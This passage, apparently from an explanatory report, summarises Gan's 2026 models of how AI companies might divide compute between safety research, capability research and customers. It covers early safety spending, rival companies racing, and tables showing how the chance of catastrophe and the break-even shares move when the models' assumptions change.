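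In the two-stage schedule, safety gets about 14% of the company's compute over the whole period. This is slightly less than with a constant share, so the improvement comes entirely from timing. In the first stage, safety gets 34% of research compute, close to the one-third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

Spending compute early works better partly because the knowledge gained reduces danger for the rest of the takeoff. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so knowledge gained in month 17 arrives too late for much of it. The service customers give up is also worth less early on, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

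Gan repeated the calculation with a starting risk of 25%, and the best schedule lowered it to 14%. This is a useful illustration for readers who find 75% too high, but it isn't independent support for the result, because Gan scaled all the danger down by the same factor. The schedule therefore removes the same proportion of the danger in both cases, a little under half.

The case for spending early depends heavily on the model's assumption that learning responds to safety's share of compute, not the amount. Suppose the company starts with 100 units of compute and has 800 after 18 months. Under the two-stage schedule, safety gets 25.8 units at the start and 40 at the end. Learning in the model is still 64% faster at the start, because safety's share is larger then. If learning instead grew with the square root of the amount, one reason to spend early would disappear, though knowledge gained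 early would still protect more of the takeoff.

Early safety research may also be less useful because the models are weaker. In Gan's baseline, later spending is better only if safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff, and even that might not be enough. Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little implies a large increase in productivity, though the increase might not continue through the takeoff.

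### How rivals would respond

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies in the same kind of takeoff. Each company gains by finishing early, because it earns profits sooner and is more likely to lead the market, but it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. The companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose one research share together to maximise joint profits, the takeoff would last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

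That agreement would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, and it is hard to imagine any company accepting that. If the companies could delay the finish by at most a year, the best research share for all of them to adopt would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

Rivals could also offset part of the benefit of a required safety share by doing more capability research. In Gan's model, when every company had to use 25% of its compute for safety, the companies raised capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. They could leave no compute for customers only because companies in the model earn no revenue from customers during the takeoff. Real companies need that revenue to pay for chips, so they would offset less of the extra safety. The result still supports combining a minimum for safety with a limit on capability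 research or a minimum for customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

The two race models from 2026 make different predictions about what happens if one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down too if they believe the company's commitment to do so. In Gan's baseline, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. The response depends on how much of the companies' future value goes to the market leader, which nobody knows.

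Neither model shows that competition explains how real companies divide their compute. Gan chose a strength of competition that would make the companies put 50% into research, so the 18-month race is as much an assumption of the model as a result.

### Which results survive different assumptions?

The table shows how the break-even point moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time. A figure above 100% means research is always the better source, because customers can't use more than 100% of the company's compute.

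| Changed assumption | Break-even share | Who should pay for extra safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | depends on how much compute customers can use afterwards |
| Chance of catastrophe between 5% and 90% | 63.5% | same as baseline |
| Takeoff of 9 or 36 months | about 61% | same as baseline |
| Danger continues after the takeoff | at most 66.2% | same as baseline |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | research |
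| Research pace rises in proportion to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | customers |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | customers |
| Extra compute loses value to customers faster | 239.9% | research |
| Customers give up 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% | research |

The break-even point hardly depends on how dangerous AI is or how long the takeoff lasts, the two things people argue about most. It depends much more on quantities that companies could measure, such as how fast research slows when it loses compute and how much customers value extra service. Until companies measure these, the 63.5% figure is too uncertain to guide policy.

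How much the chance of catastrophe falls depends mostly on how productive safety research is. Gan inferred that productivity from another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that strict risk limits would lower the chance from 75% to 40%. Gan treated those limits as a 12-month pause at the start. The next table compares the starting split with a constant 14.5% for safety, again funded by customers.

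| Assumption about safety research | Chance of catastrophe with 5% for safety | With 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| One and a half times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Learning depends on the amount of compute | 59% | 35% |
| Danger continues after the takeoff | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75% | 59% |

More safety compute lowers the risk in every row, but the reduction ranges from less than one percentage point to 24. The finding that extra safety compute helps is therefore much more robust than any estimate of how much it helps. Assuming that learning depends on the amount of compute makes the same safety share more valuable but weakens the case for spending early.

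Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute might advance capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. This spillover raises the risk only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%, but it also brings better models to customers sooner. Safety research then costs customers less, so a regulator could use more compute for it within the same budget.

A regulator who sets a fixed share in advance would miss this opportunity. Gan tested fixed shares against 13 possible versions of how safety research works. Without spillover, the chosen share was never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best constant share for that version. With spillover, it was up to 5.9 points worse at the 11.5% budget. Finding out in advance whether safety work had spillover would have removed that loss, but finding out whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it.
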